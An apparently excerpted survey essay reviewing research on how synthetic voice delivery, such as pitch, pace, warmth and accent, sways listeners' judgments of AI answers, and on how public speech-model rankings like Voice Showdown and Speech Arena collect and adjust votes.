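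In *The Sound of Intellect* (2015), Juliana Schroeder and Nicholas Epley had business students record a pitch explaining why an employer should hire them. Evaluators watched the pitch, listened to it or read a transcript. Those who heard it thought the candidate was more intelligent, thoughtful and competent than those who read it did, and they were more interested in hiring the candidate. Adding video made no further difference. Professional recruiters reacted the same way. Written pitches also did better when actors or untrained adults, rather than the candidates themselves, read them aloud.

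Some of this could be listeners judging the candidate accurately. A voice carries information about how someone thinks, and transcribed speech often looks clumsy. The experiments in which other people read the pitches aloud make that explanation less likely, because listeners can't tell from an actor's voice how well the candidate thinks.

In *How the Voice Persuades* (2020), Alex Van Zant and Jonah Berger asked speakers to read a message, such as a product review, either normally or in a way meant to persuade listeners. The persuasive speakers talked louder and more expressively, varying their volume more. Listeners became more favourable to what these speakers recommended, even when they noticed the attempt to persuade. The delivery helped because it made the speakers seem more confident but no less sincere, so listeners took them to believe more strongly in what they were recommending.

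### Why delivery might change opinions of the content

One explanation is that people mistake ease of understanding for truth. A sentence that is easy to follow feels familiar, and familiar claims seem more likely to be true. If so, anything that makes speech harder to follow should make it less believable, even when the speaker isn't at fault. The experiments on audio quality fit this explanation well, but the lecture experiments fit it less well because a hesitant lecturer can still be audible. *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?*, a commentary on this research from Improve with Metacognition, distinguishes a lecturer's fluency from perceptual fluency, the ease of making out words or letters.

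In *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?*, Shiri Lev-Ari and Boaz Keysar (2010) tested whether a foreign accent makes statements less believable. They had native and non-native English speakers read out trivia such as "Ants don't sleep." They told listeners that the speakers were only passing on statements from the experimenter, so that prejudice about what foreigners know shouldn't matter. Listeners still thought the statements slightly less likely to be true when the speaker had an accent. Lev-Ari and Keysar concluded that listeners mistook the extra effort of understanding the accent for a reason to doubt the claim.

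Other researchers have had trouble repeating the result. Souza and Markman found no such effect in a series of experiments (*Foreign accent does not influence cognitive judgments*, 2013), and Ladina Stocker (2017) found none in Switzerland. Because the results are mixed, the effect is probably small or depends on how hard the accent is to follow. Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues also mention a study in which people preferred voice agents that shared their accent, whatever the agent's expertise. That preference could equally come from ease of understanding or from a liking for people who seem similar.

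Listeners might instead treat a confident voice as evidence that the speaker knows the answer. If so, the effect should depend on prosody that conveys certainty, and it should weaken or reverse when listeners suspect the confidence is faked. The poker experiment and Van Zant and Berger's results both fit this explanation. But it can't explain why a tinny recording makes research seem less important, since the researcher sounds just as sure in the tinny recording as in the clear one.

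Torre suggested that a halo effect could help explain why people trust smiling voices. This effect could also spread from the speaker to the message. If so, ratings of the speaker and the content should rise and fall together, and a likeable voice should improve ratings of whatever the listener is judging. Newman and Schwarz found that opinions of the researcher and the research fell together, which fits a halo effect, but ease of understanding could also have affected both ratings directly.

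Two results would help separate these explanations. If ratings of the content changed while ratings of the speaker stayed the same, that would count against a halo effect. It would also help to find a voice that listeners like but don't hear as authoritative. Experiments with synthetic voices have produced some evidence of both.

### Hearing an AI's answer as well as reading it

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) tested 2,165 American adults aged 18 to 90. Each participant clicked on 20 ready-made questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking, and an imitation chatbot displayed a prepared answer to each. Half only read the answers, while the other half also heard a female synthetic voice from Google read them aloud. After each answer, participants rated its accuracy on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "completely" accurate.

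The voice raised the accuracy ratings slightly. Cohn and colleagues report a coefficient of 0.1 from a model of the log-odds of a higher rating. Such models usually code the two groups as +1 and −1, which would make the difference between them 0.2. For a typical participant, that would raise the chance of calling an answer completely accurate from about 33% to about 38%.

The study measured this difference less precisely than its statistics suggest. The standard error for the accuracy ratings is 0.004, about a seventh of that for the same comparison in the risk ratings, although participants' accuracy ratings varied at least as much. Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026), in *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, later re-analysed data from 1,485 of the same participants and got nearly the same estimate with a much more believable margin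 of error. The odds ratio was 1.12 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.22) for the voice group against the average of the two groups, or about 1.25 against text alone. The voice had a similar effect in every generation from Gen Z to baby boomers. Because it uses the same data, the second paper isn't an independent replication.

In the 2024 study, participants who heard the voice didn't find the system more trustworthy overall, and they were just as likely to say they would check an answer elsewhere. Perceived accuracy changed but trust didn't, which is some evidence against a halo. The evidence isn't strong, because each person rated accuracy 20 times and trustworthiness only once, so a small effect on trust would have been harder to detect. In the 2026 analysis, people who heard the voice also rated the system as slightly more competent, but that difference was no longer statistically significant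 when the analysis adjusted for education, gender and ethnicity.

The experiment doesn't show why the voice helped. Everyone could read the answer, so the voice only supplemented the text. It may have made the system seem more human, or kept people's attention on the answer for longer. The experiment also used only one voice, so it can't show whether a warm or confident voice would have done better than a flat one.

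### Authoritative and friendly voices in Mandarin

Zhang and colleagues compared synthetic voices in a study of how a company might use one to steer its customers. They made a neutral female Mandarin voice and five others meant to sound authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent or uncertain, each at a normal and an exaggerated strength. In a test, 24 listeners identified the type of voice correctly 72% of the time. Another 36 people, with an average age of about 23, then used the voices in shopping and question-answering tasks.

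In one question-answering task, participants chose which of several pieces of information to accept, and the researchers wanted them to pick a false one. They picked it 22.7% of the time when the voice was neutral and 77.3% when it was authoritative. An emotional voice raised the figure by the same amount, from 27.2% to 81.8%, while a friendly voice raised it less, from 34.8% to 55.9%.

These effects are far larger than Cohn's, but there are good reasons to be cautious about their size. The percentages for the authoritative voice would fit 5 and 17 choices out of 22, so a few people choosing differently could change them a lot. The paper's most dramatic figure, an increase of more than 2,000% in a shopping task, is a rise from 2.9% to 61.7%, and the 2.9% could be a single choice. Listeners may also have chosen the false option partly because it stood out, if it came in a distinctive voice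 and the alternatives in a neutral one. The emotional voice was more than four semitones higher than the neutral one, a difference listeners would easily notice.

When participants rated their trust in a claim from 1 to 7, the effects were much smaller and often went in the opposite direction. The emotional voice raised trust from 4.97 to 5.20 in one task but lowered it from 4.41 to 3.47 in another, which suggests that emotional speech doesn't make claims seem truer in general. Zhang and colleagues didn't use the authoritative voice in the rating tasks, so it's unclear whether that voice makes a single claim more believable or only makes listeners more likely to choose it over competing claims.

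The friendly voice is the most relevant to warm delivery, and its effect depended on the task:

| Task | Neutral voice | Friendly voice |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping: intention to buy | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Shopping: discouraging returns and bad reviews | 3.29 | 3.85 |
| Questions: trust in a claim | 4.91 | 4.42 |
| Questions: credibility of a review | 4.27 | 3.73 |

Participants' comments suggest that they were judging whether the voice suited the occasion, whereas a simple halo effect would have raised all four ratings. One thought the friendly voice was too casual, as if the speaker wasn't taking the subject seriously, and another said it sounded like a sales pitch. Pias and colleagues heard similar comments about the cheerful voice they tested. A listener who associates friendliness with selling has a reason to trust a friendly voice less on matters of fact.

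However, the labels don't always match the sound. Zhang and colleagues designed the friendly voice to be slightly higher than the neutral one, but at normal strength its pitch averaged 225 Hz, compared with 248 Hz for neutral. The uncertain voice was meant to pause often, but pauses took up 38% of its recordings, only slightly more than the 36% in the neutral ones. It was slower than the neutral voice, and most listeners in the earlier test recognised it as uncertain, but it didn't lower trust in the answers. We can infer little from that result about the effect of longer or more frequent hesitations.

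Cohn showed that a voice can make accurate prepared answers seem slightly more accurate. Zhang's target claims were false, and some voices could make people more likely to choose them. Neither set of experiments tested whether a confident voice makes people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. That would require right and wrong answers, each delivered with and without a confident voice.

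## Which voice do listeners choose when the words are the same?

When two recordings have the same words, listeners tend to choose the one that has no long pauses and doesn't sound flat. They also want the tone to suit the situation, so a cheerful or dramatic voice can lose to a plainer one. Their choice also depends on what they are asked, because the voice that sounds most like a real person is often not the one they would rather talk to.

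These tests ask listeners about the voice, so a preference for a lively one isn't delivery bias.

### Sounding human and being good to talk to

In the study by Girard and colleagues at Fluid Concepts Research, the 120 customer-service lines came from actors improvising as agents, and each was 8 to 30 words long. The six commercial systems read the transcripts in eight stock voices each, with no information about the conversation and no instructions about tone. The researchers then passed every recording through a simulated phone line and matched their volume, which reduced differences in audio quality.

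On each trial, a listener heard the customer and then two versions of the agent's reply. About half of the 654 US listeners said which agent sounded more like a real person, and the others said which they would prefer to talk to, so one answer couldn't influence the other. In one study, 455 listeners compared the systems with each other, and in another, 199 compared a system with the original actor.

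The two questions ranked the systems differently. These are the chances that a listener would choose each of four systems over an average one:

| System | Sounds more like a real person | Would prefer to talk to |
|---|---|---|
| Rime | 68% | 49% |
| Deepgram | 55% | 40% |
| ElevenLabs | 51% | 61% |
| Google | 33% | 49% |

The change for ElevenLabs could be due to chance, but the other three are statistically significant. Of the remaining two systems, Cartesia came first on preference and nearly tied with Rime for first on human-likeness, while OpenAI came last on both. A developer who asked listeners only about human-likeness would clearly favor Rime over Google, though listeners were equally willing to talk to either.

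Listeners chose the synthetic voice over the actor in 19% of trials when judging human-likeness and 36% when choosing whom they'd rather talk to. Cartesia reached 49% on preference, so people were about as happy to talk to it as to the actor. Some of the rise from 19% to 36% may only mean that people disagree more about whom they'd like to talk to than about who sounds human, since disagreement pulls any such percentage towards 50%. But disagreement alone wouldn't change how the systems rank against each other. Girard and colleagues tested for this in the comparisons between systems and found that disagreement couldn't account for the differences.

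A bored or curt agent can sound perfectly human, so a listener might reasonably prefer a voice that sounds less human. This affects how to read older research, because most listening tests ask about "naturalness", which could mean sounding like a person or sounding right for the job. In *What is Naturalness?*, Pandey, Le Maguer and Harte (2025) note that researchers have long considered the term poorly defined and left listeners to interpret it for themselves, so listeners in the same test may be rating different qualities.

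Girard and colleagues also tried three widely used programs that predict naturalness ratings, and none predicted which agent people would rather talk to. All three scored the actors below every synthetic system, and two tended to give higher scores to the recordings that listeners found less human.

### The particular voice matters nearly as much as the system

Each company offers many voices, and listeners liked some more than others. Girard and colleagues used a version of the Bradley–Terry model that adjusts a system's strength up or down for each voice. Voices within a system varied 82% as much as the systems did in human-likeness and 73% as much in preference, although the preference figure could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 93%.

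Switching to another voice from the same company can change the result nearly as much as switching companies, though this varied by company. Google's eight voices were rated almost the same on human-likeness, while Deepgram's ratings differed widely. A test that uses one voice per system therefore can't show whether listeners liked the system or just that voice. Votes on AI assistants have the same problem, since each assistant normally speaks in its own voice.

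### Pace, pauses and pitch

The researchers also measured seven features of each recording to see which were associated with being chosen. On both questions, listeners tended to choose faster recordings and those with fewer pauses between clauses. When asked whom they'd rather talk to, they also favoured more pitch variation and a sharper fall in pitch on the last word. Goupil's listeners had heard falling pitch as a sign of certainty, so listeners may partly prefer agents who sound sure.

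Pitch variation was the only feature whose effect clearly differed between preference and human-likeness. Girard and colleagues estimate that having one standard deviation more pitch variation than the other recording multiplies a recording's odds of being chosen by a factor 1.25 times as large for preference as for human-likeness (95% confidence interval for this ratio of odds ratios, 1.10 to 1.41). If the extra variation made no difference to which agent sounded human, so that listeners split 50–50 on that question, the livelier recording would win about 56% of the preference votes.

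These results are correlations, because the researchers measured recordings that already differed in many ways and didn't alter the pitch or pauses. A voice with lively pitch may also have a pleasanter tone or sound friendlier, and listeners may have been responding to that. The analysis considered all seven features together, so differences in speed alone don't explain the effect of pitch variation. The results were also similar whether or not the analysis set aside overall differences between systems. But it couldn't adjust for features that nobody measured, including average pitch and how warm the voice sounded, so increasing the pitch variation of a dull voice might not make it more appealing to listeners.

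*Finding the Human Voice in AI* (Bakkouche, McGhee and colleagues, 2025) gives firmer, experimental evidence about flat speech. The researchers took recordings of three people reading from children's stories and cut the pitch variation to 30% of the original, leaving the timing and loudness alone. Twenty-eight British listeners rated how natural the recordings sounded from 0 to 100, and the flattened ones scored clearly lower than the originals. The flattened recordings scored no better than XTTS-v2, an open-source voice clone in the same test.

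In the customer-service study, by contrast, pitch variation had no clear link with sounding human. The results probably differ because removing 70% of the variation is a drastic change, while the differences between the commercial systems were much smaller. The experiment also didn't test adding variation to a voice that already has a normal amount, so it supports the claim that listeners dislike flat voices but not the broader claim that they prefer the most expressive one.

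### What predicted preference in ten Indian languages

Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, ran a far larger comparison. Seven systems read 5,357 sentences in ten Indian languages, and 1,915 native speakers made more than 120,000 comparisons. Each rater saw the text, heard two recordings and chose one of them, or answered "both good" or "both bad". The software then locked that answer and showed six more questions about the same two recordings:

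- intelligibility, including correct pronunciation
- expressiveness
- voice quality
- liveliness
- hallucinations, such as skipped words or stray sounds
- background noise

The researchers trained a classifier to predict the overall choice from the six detailed answers. They trained it on some of the languages and tested it on five others, where it was right 86.1% of the time. They then used a method called SHAP to measure how far each answer moved each prediction towards one recording or the other. Expressiveness and intelligibility had the most influence, followed by liveliness and voice quality. Noise and hallucinations had the least, probably because most of the systems rarely produced either.

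Anand and colleagues defined "expressiveness" as the appropriateness of the prosody, intonation and emotional delivery, so a restrained reading could win on expressiveness if it suited the sentence. The question about liveliness, which covered energy and pacing, is a closer measure of which recording had more expressive delivery, and it ranked third.

Locking the vote stops raters from changing their overall choice once they start thinking about the details, but that choice can still influence how they rate the details. A rater who has just picked a recording may rate it higher on every question.

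One bias in ratings is the halo effect. In *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024), crowdworkers who rated several criteria at once gave scores that bunched together, which suggests they weren't judging each one separately.

The other reason is the choice itself. Psychologists usually study the effect of choosing by asking people to rate some items, choose between two that they rated equally, and then rate everything again. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes the usual finding that people rate the chosen item higher than before, the rejected one lower, or both. One explanation is that a close choice is uncomfortable, and people ease the discomfort by deciding it wasn't so close. But Izuma and Murayama (2013) warn in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* that many studies have ignored a serious flaw in the method. First ratings are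 imprecise, so a choice between two "equal" items may reveal a preference that people already had.

A rater might choose a recording because the speaker sounds kind, then tick the same recording for clarity, liveliness and everything else. The classifier could predict that choice perfectly from the answer about clarity, even though clarity didn't influence it. A high success rate therefore doesn't show that raters weighed the six qualities before choosing.

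Raters could tell the qualities apart at least some of the time. They rated ElevenLabs, Cartesia's Sonic 3 and a system called Bulbul well on intelligibility but noticeably lower on expressiveness and liveliness. The ranking of which qualities mattered is therefore probably at least partly accurate. Giving the detailed questions to people who hadn't cast the overall vote would show how accurate it is.

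### Who runs the public rankings, and what they ask

Askable Labs (2026) runs VOICE-H, a comparison of synthetic voices based on its collection of more than 40,000 recorded user interviews. The company picked 100 passages in which English speakers talked about something emotional, such as a frustrating experience, and had 17 systems speak the same words. Raters compared these versions with each other and with the original recordings, making 15,217 comparisons by October 2026. For each pair, they judged naturalness, pronunciation accuracy, and whether the emotion and tone matched the text. They then gave an overall preference and explained it.

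Emotion and tone predicted the overall preference best, with a weight of 46%, compared with 35% for naturalness and 19% for accuracy. Askable Labs deliberately chose emotional passages, so tone was bound to matter more than it would in a weather forecast. The same person also gave all the ratings for a pair, so a halo effect is possible here too.

Pronunciation came last in VOICE-H but near the top in the Indian study, probably because the Indian sentences were harder to read. Most mixed in English words, and many contained numerals or formulas, so the systems had more chances to mispronounce something. A quality can only decide a vote if the two recordings differ in it, so these weights depend on the sentences and systems as well as on what listeners value.

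Whether synthetic speech outscores human speech depends a great deal on which human recordings it is compared with. In VOICE-H, eight of the 17 systems scored higher overall than the real people, whereas actors usually won in the customer-service study. The people in VOICE-H were interviewees who often described emotional events in a matter-of-fact way, and many had poor microphones or noisy rooms. Of 458 complaints about recording quality, 180 concerned the human clips. In the customer-service study, the actors were performing, and everyone sounded as if they were on the phone.

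In VOICE-H, the recording on the right-hand side of the screen won 53.9% of the votes that weren't ties. That is 3.9 points above an even split, compared with 6 points for the 56% result in the pitch example above. Askable Labs assigned the sides at random, so this shouldn't favour any system.

The best-known ranking is the Speech Arena run by Artificial Analysis, the company behind the live-call comparison described earlier. According to the *Speech Arena* page, visitors play at least three seconds of two clips and vote for their "preferred voice", with no option to declare a tie. The texts come from customer service, entertainment, assistants and the explanation of facts. According to the *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, the company evens out the volume before anyone votes, and most votes come from a paid panel of native speakers. The company also says it takes no money from the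 companies it tests for a listing or a favourable result.

In one version of the arena, each system uses up to eight of its own voices, and companies can request particular ones. Since voices differ so much, a good choice could raise a company's rank without any improvement in its technology. In the other version, every system clones the same eight professionally recorded speakers, four American and four British. This removes most of the advantage of an attractive speaker and leaves differences in pacing, prosody, pronunciation and sound quality.

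Even then, a clone doesn't have to speak the way the original person did. On 9 October 2026, a system from the video company HeyGen led this version with a score of 1201, according to *HeyGen Voice* (2026). The next system had 1182, so HeyGen's would be expected to win about 53% of votes between the two. HeyGen's system can either copy the original speaker's delivery or change the delivery and acoustics to suit a picture, such as one of a podcast studio, and it competed using the second setting. Voters in the arena never hear the original speaker, so they can't penalise a clone for sounding more polished than the person.

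HeyGen also compared the two settings in its own listening tests, using the same speakers and scripts. When asked which voice they would choose to narrate a whole lesson, listeners with a preference picked the studio version 73.6% of the time. It got 58.6% on naturalness, and only 27.9% thought it sounded more like the original speaker. HeyGen was testing its own product, and the studio version also had much clearer sound, so delivery can't explain all of the preference. But the gap between the narrator and naturalness results again shows how much the result depends on the wording of the question.

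A rival ranking, Design Arena's *Audio Realism Benchmark*, is based only on which of two voices expert listeners think sounds more human. The customer-service results suggest that it need not match a ranking of preferred voices, even if both are accurate.

### Does the warmer voice always win?

None of these large tests set out to vary warmth, so they can't show directly that listeners prefer warmer voices. Some evidence suggests that listeners don't always prefer them. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), listeners judging quality and naturalness chose a happy recording over a neutral one by the same speaker 41% of the time, counting ties as half, although this result came from only 15 pairs.

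Tuttösí, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *EmojiVoice*, tested the same three voices in two different jobs. One was a flat standard voice. Another was pleasant throughout, using speech recorded with a slightly smiling emoji as the prompt. The third used the same speaker as the pleasant voice but changed emotion from phrase to phrase, with 11 emojis to choose from. Twenty-four people watched a robot use each voice to help someone with a coffee machine, and then to tell a fairy tale. They rated the voices out of 10:

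| Voice | Helper: expressive | Helper: suitable | Story: expressive | Story: suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1.71 | 4.54 | 2.95 | 4.17 |
| Pleasant | 5.71 | 6.96 | 4.04 | 5.29 |
| Changing emotions | 7.42 | 5.25 | 7.75 | 6.08 |

Listeners found the changing voice the most expressive in both jobs, but they preferred it only for reading the story. For the helper, most people preferred the pleasant voice, and some found the changing voice sassy or judgmental. People thought the flat voice sounded tired or depressed when it was helping, but neutral when it was reading. In each job, three people, all men, liked the flat voice best because they thought a robot should sound like a robot.

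A serious weakness of the experiment is that everyone heard the voices in the same order, and in both jobs the winner was the voice they heard last. The helper's script also contained irritable lines, because Tuttösí and colleagues had asked a chatbot to write dialogue that used every emoji. A voice that acted out those lines was bound to sound rude, and the pleasant voice may have won as a helper because it toned them down.

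The comments in VOICE-H show the same pattern and come from many more people. Raters complained most often about flat delivery (1,128 times), but complaints about the wrong emotion (500) and too much emotion (452) together came close. ElevenLabs' newest system had the highest score, and among comments on its 420 defeats, 34 called it dramatic or over the top and only 6 called it flat. Cartesia's Sonic 3.5 drew many remarks about its "breathy" or "sexy" voice, which some raters enjoyed and others found quite wrong for the subject. *Creakiness, Breathiness, and Nasality Contribute to the Perceived Suitability of Synthesized Speech* (Lameris and Ward, 2025) also links breathiness to whether a synthetic voice seems suitable.

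Several research groups now measure suitability in its own right. *Evaluating the Expressive Appropriateness of Speech in Rich Contexts* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines expressive appropriateness as how well the delivery matches what the speaker is trying to convey, given what has happened so far. In one example, a line sounds reproachful or even angry on its own, but the preceding conversation shows that it should convey restrained amusement. Expressing the reproach or anger more intensely would make the delivery less appropriate.

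Eighteen graduate students scored speech from Mandarin audiobooks from 0 to 5 on this scale, with the surrounding story in front of them. The researchers then trained a model to predict the scores. Its predictions correlated with the students' scores at 0.61 without any surrounding text and at 0.72 with 15 lines of the story. The text added no information about how the line sounded, so the improvement suggests that the students' judgments depended on the situation.

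Other rating schemes separate the amount of expression from its fit. Raters for *Beyond Naturalness* gave one score for expressiveness, with lower marks for robotic or exaggerated delivery, and another for whether the type of emotion suited the words. A condolence message in a cheerful voice could score well on expressiveness but poorly on emotion. *PromptTTSD* (2026), which presents a system for generating spoken dialogue, has raters read the conversation before scoring, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well the delivery fits it.

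People don't always agree about what fits. The students in the audiobook study agreed closely, with a coefficient of 0.87, but they had trained together on the task and were also co-authors of the paper. The three linguists who rated isolated sentences for *Beyond Naturalness* reached only 0.46 on expressiveness and 0.60 on emotional fit, compared with 0.82 on whether the right syllable was stressed. The two studies used different measures of agreement, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, it must be harder to agree on the right tone for a sentence when nobody knows who is saying it or why.

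Voters in the Speech Arena are in a similar position because they hear two clips without any preceding conversation. They may like a bright "I can help you with that" without knowing whether the customer asked about opening hours or reported a stolen card. The customer-service study avoided this problem by playing the customer's words first.

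## What decides the vote when the replies also differ in content?

Content and voice both affect the vote, but existing comparisons don't show how much each contributes. People often reject a reply because the model misheard them or left something out. They also choose some of a model's voices much more often than others, and a pleasant voice may make them think better of the answer itself.

### How people vote in Voice Showdown

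Scale launched Voice Showdown, the live comparison described earlier, in March 2026. It uses real requests from users. In one, a user mentioned having an interview that day with Quest Management, and a model replied with information about risk management.

A comparison starts while someone is talking to a model of their choice on ChatLab, Scale's chat platform. According to Gosai and colleagues, the platform sends fewer than 5% of spoken requests to a second model as well. It leaves out recordings shorter than five seconds and filler such as "thanks". The median request lasts 11 seconds.

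Users would recognise their current model by its voice, so the platform gives that model a different voice from its own range. It also pairs voices of the same gender. Both replies start loading at the same moment so that a faster model has no advantage, but reply A always plays first. A transcript of each reply appears on screen.

Users must hear three seconds of each reply before they vote. Votes for "both" or "neither" count as ties, and users can then tick reasons for disliking the loser. According to VentureBeat's *Scale AI launches Voice Showdown*, the app switches the user to the winning model for the rest of the conversation. This discourages careless voting, but it may also encourage people to pick the model they would enjoy listening to, even if the other one gave a slightly better answer.

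At a normal speaking rate, people hear only 12 to 18 syllables in three seconds. That is enough to form an impression of the voice, but a long reply may not have reached its main point by then. A user could therefore judge the voice from the opening and the content from the transcript. Some users seem to look at the transcript, because replies with more headings, bullet points and other formatting win slightly more votes, though formatting can't be heard.

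### What the results suggest about voice and content

The best evidence that the voice affects the vote comes from comparing different voices of the same model. Gosai and colleagues found that one model's best voice had a win rate 30 percentage points higher than its worst. Because the same model produced both sets of replies, a difference in knowledge or reasoning is unlikely to explain the gap.

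This gap probably overstates how much the choice of voice usually matters, because it compares the two extremes for a single unnamed model. Some of it could also be luck. If a model had eight equally popular voices and each took part in 100 votes, the luckiest voice would still finish about 14 points ahead of the unluckiest on average. With 400 votes each, the gap would be about 7 points. Gosai and colleagues don't give the number of votes for each voice.

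The evidence doesn't establish VentureBeat's claim that the difference is purely one of audio presentation. A model that generates speech directly may word its replies differently when it uses another voice, and the voices may have answered different requests in different languages. The result also doesn't show that users wanted warmth. They may have disliked the worst voice because it was flat, mispronounced words, or had an unfamiliar accent.

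The reasons that users tick are evidence that content matters. Two of the three, a misheard request and an insufficient answer, concern content, since both would be visible in a transcript. The top voices tended to lose for these reasons, not because of how they sounded. Gosai and colleagues conclude that once a voice sounds good enough, the winner is the model that heard the user correctly and answered fully. This is plausible, but part of the pattern is automatic, because a voice that people like will seldom lose because of its sound, so most of its losses must have some other cause.

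Content also mattered more as conversations went on. Insufficient answers accounted for 23% of failures on the first turn and 43% from the eleventh turn onwards. Early on, the main problem was mishearing, especially with short requests. The larger share doesn't necessarily mean that the answers got worse, because every decided vote has a loser, and if mishearing becomes less common, other faults must account for more of the losses. People who continue for eleven turns may also ask for different things from people who stop after one.

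Some failures were so bad that a nicer voice would probably not have helped. GPT Realtime 1.5, an OpenAI model, answered about 20% of non-English requests in English. Mishearing accounted for 51% of its failures.

### What the style controls leave out

Scale adjusts its main ranking for which reply played first and which model the user had already been talking to. Playing first gave a reply a slight advantage, while users showed no preference for their current model. A second ranking, which Scale calls style-controlled, also adjusts for the length of each reply in tokens and for the amount of markdown, the code that produces headings and bullet points. In simplified form, the calculation is:

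log-odds that A wins = s(A) − s(B) + a × (A's position) + b × (A's extra length) + c × (A's extra formatting)

As before, s is a model's strength. The calculation estimates a, b and c from the votes at the same time as the strengths. If users tend to choose longer replies, b is positive, and a wordy model gets less credit for its wins. These are the scores for spoken replies on 18 March 2026:

| Model | Main ranking | Style-controlled ranking |
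|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio | 1060 | 1075 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 1059 | 1102 |
| Grok Voice | 1024 | 1093 |
| Qwen 3 Omni | 1000 | 1000 |
| GPT Realtime | 962 | 1015 |
| GPT Realtime 1.5 | 920 | 973 |

Scale fixes Qwen's score at 1000 in both rankings, so the other models rise in the adjusted one mainly because Qwen had benefited from its longer replies. On the usual Elo scale, Grok's expected share of votes against Qwen rises from 53% to 63% with the adjustment. But a longer reply may be more complete, so the adjustment can also remove credit that a model earned through its content.

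Neither ranking adjusts for pitch, speaking rate or expressiveness, so any votes won by a lively voice still count toward a model's rank. The token count depends only on the text, so slow and fast readings of the same words count as equally long. Matching voices by gender reduces the difference in pitch but doesn't remove it, since two women's voices can be an octave apart. Scale could add audio measurements to the formula.

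### Why it is hard to call a vote wrong

A vote can be wrong only if one reply was better by some standard other than the vote itself. Many requests in Voice Showdown have no such standard. Gosai and colleagues report that 81% are conversational or open-ended and that most requests have no verifiable answer.

However, 81% probably overstates the share of requests that can't be checked. It equals the sum of chitchat (40%), "open QA" (33%) and brainstorming (8%). Open QA usually means questions asked without a source text, and many of those have a right answer, including the question about February 2028. For such questions, researchers could check how often users chose a wrong reply over a right one. Scale's ranking doesn't include this check.

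The reasons that users tick can make delivery bias look like evidence that people vote on content. Suppose a friendly voice makes "either twenty-eight or twenty-nine" seem like the more complete answer. The listener would vote for it and honestly report that the other response was insufficient. Scale would then record a content failure, even though the voice had decided the vote.

The tick boxes also cover only the losing model's faults. A user who found both voices acceptable but one of them charming can say so in an optional comment, but the closest box to tick is that the other model "sounded worse". Asking for the vote before the reasons, as Anand and colleagues also do, doesn't stop people from inventing a sensible explanation afterwards. People may also notice a voice without knowing how it affected their judgment. Zhang and colleagues found that synthetic voices influenced people who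 could generally tell the styles apart.

### Asking about one ability at a time

A vote should be easier to interpret when the question is more specific. In *MTalk-Bench*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) told raters which ability to judge, such as reasoning or recognising emotion. The abilities fell into three groups: meaning, tone of voice and background sound. Raters heard the user's side of the conversation and replies from two unnamed systems, chose the better reply on the given ability, and briefly explained why.

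The researchers then used the explanations to filter the votes. A program flagged a vote if the rater mentioned something irrelevant, such as a natural accent in a task about something else. Together with checks for spam and careless answers, this reduced 1,912 comparisons to 1,602. The filter can't catch a rater who liked a voice but wrote that the reasoning was clearer.

Raters may not have fully separated the abilities they were scoring. Across ten AI systems and a set of human replies, scores for meaning and tone of voice had a correlation of about 0.85. A halo effect could produce this, but so could real differences in quality, because a well-made system may be good at both. The tone tasks also included understanding the user's emotions, so those scores don't measure delivery alone.

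MTalk-Bench also had people score each reply against a checklist, which offers another way to look for the voice's influence. On tasks about meaning, the human replies met 64% of the checklist items and VITA-Audio's met 80%, yet the two scored almost the same in the pairwise vote (1005 and 1004). Raters may have liked hearing a real person, but the checklist may also have given too much credit for detail. There were also only 584 votes on meaning across all the systems, and Du and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences in score.

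Jiang and colleagues published an earlier benchmark, S2S-Arena, in 2025. In it, people also compare spoken replies, but only for single exchanges, whereas MTalk-Bench uses conversations with several turns. S2S-Arena covers tone of voice as well as meaning, so a vote for the better-sounding reply may be what the benchmark is meant to record.

### What happens when people read the replies

In Talk Arena, people speak their requests but read the replies, so the voice of a reply can't influence the vote. For *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models*, Li, Held and colleagues (2025) used it to collect 7,500 votes from 484 people on six systems. They listened to 100 of the requests and found that half were questions about knowledge.

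They also read 100 of the explanations people gave for their votes. The level of detail came up in 31% and helpfulness in 24%, but accuracy in only 11%. If people who vote on spoken replies also pay little attention to accuracy, a distracting voice needn't be the reason. How human the reply seemed also came up in 11%. One person liked a model for being "friendly and inquisitive", while another preferred an AI that admitted it couldn't have opinions. Warm wording can evidently win votes without a warm voice, though it doesn't appeal to everyone.

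The system with the most votes was a simple cascade of the Whisper speech recogniser and a small Llama language model, although GPT-4o had done best on standard tests. Preference can therefore differ from measured ability even when the replies aren't spoken.

In Voice Showdown's text mode, GPT Realtime would be expected to win about 33% of votes against Qwen 3 Omni. With spoken replies, its expected share rises to 45%. The voice may well explain part of this increase, though not necessarily all of it, because users' main complaint about Qwen's spoken replies was how they sounded.

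But hearing a reply can change which one people prefer even when both replies have the same voice. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, used 100 requests, each with two AI-written replies. One group read the replies, while another heard a single neutral synthetic voice read them aloud. About nine people from each group rated each reply from 1 to 100. Going by average ratings, the two groups favoured the same reply for only 53 of the 100 requests, about what chance would produce.

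Some of this disagreement is noise. By a rough calculation, averages this reliable would have matched for about 78 requests if the groups had valued the same things. The true figure is probably lower, because the reliability estimates are for single replies, not the gap between two replies to the same request. Even so, 53 matches is low enough to suggest that people judge a reply differently when they hear it. For example, both groups rated longer replies higher, but the effect was over a quarter smaller among listeners.

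Listeners also rated audio quality, and those who rated it higher tended to rate the response itself higher too. This could be a halo effect, or some people may rate everything generously.

### Preferring a call that didn't work

The Speech Agent Arena, the live-call comparison described earlier, does have a standard other than the vote. Of its 35 scenarios, 15 require an action such as a booking or an order. In one scenario, a new dental patient asks for an appointment on Tuesday at 9:30, or the earliest free morning if that time is taken. The caller makes the same request to both models and then has to choose one, with no ties allowed.

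According to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, one AI judge reads the transcript to confirm that the caller stuck to the task. Another checks the record of the model's actions to see whether it made the correct booking or order. Neither judge hears the call, so a pleasant voice can't improve the result.

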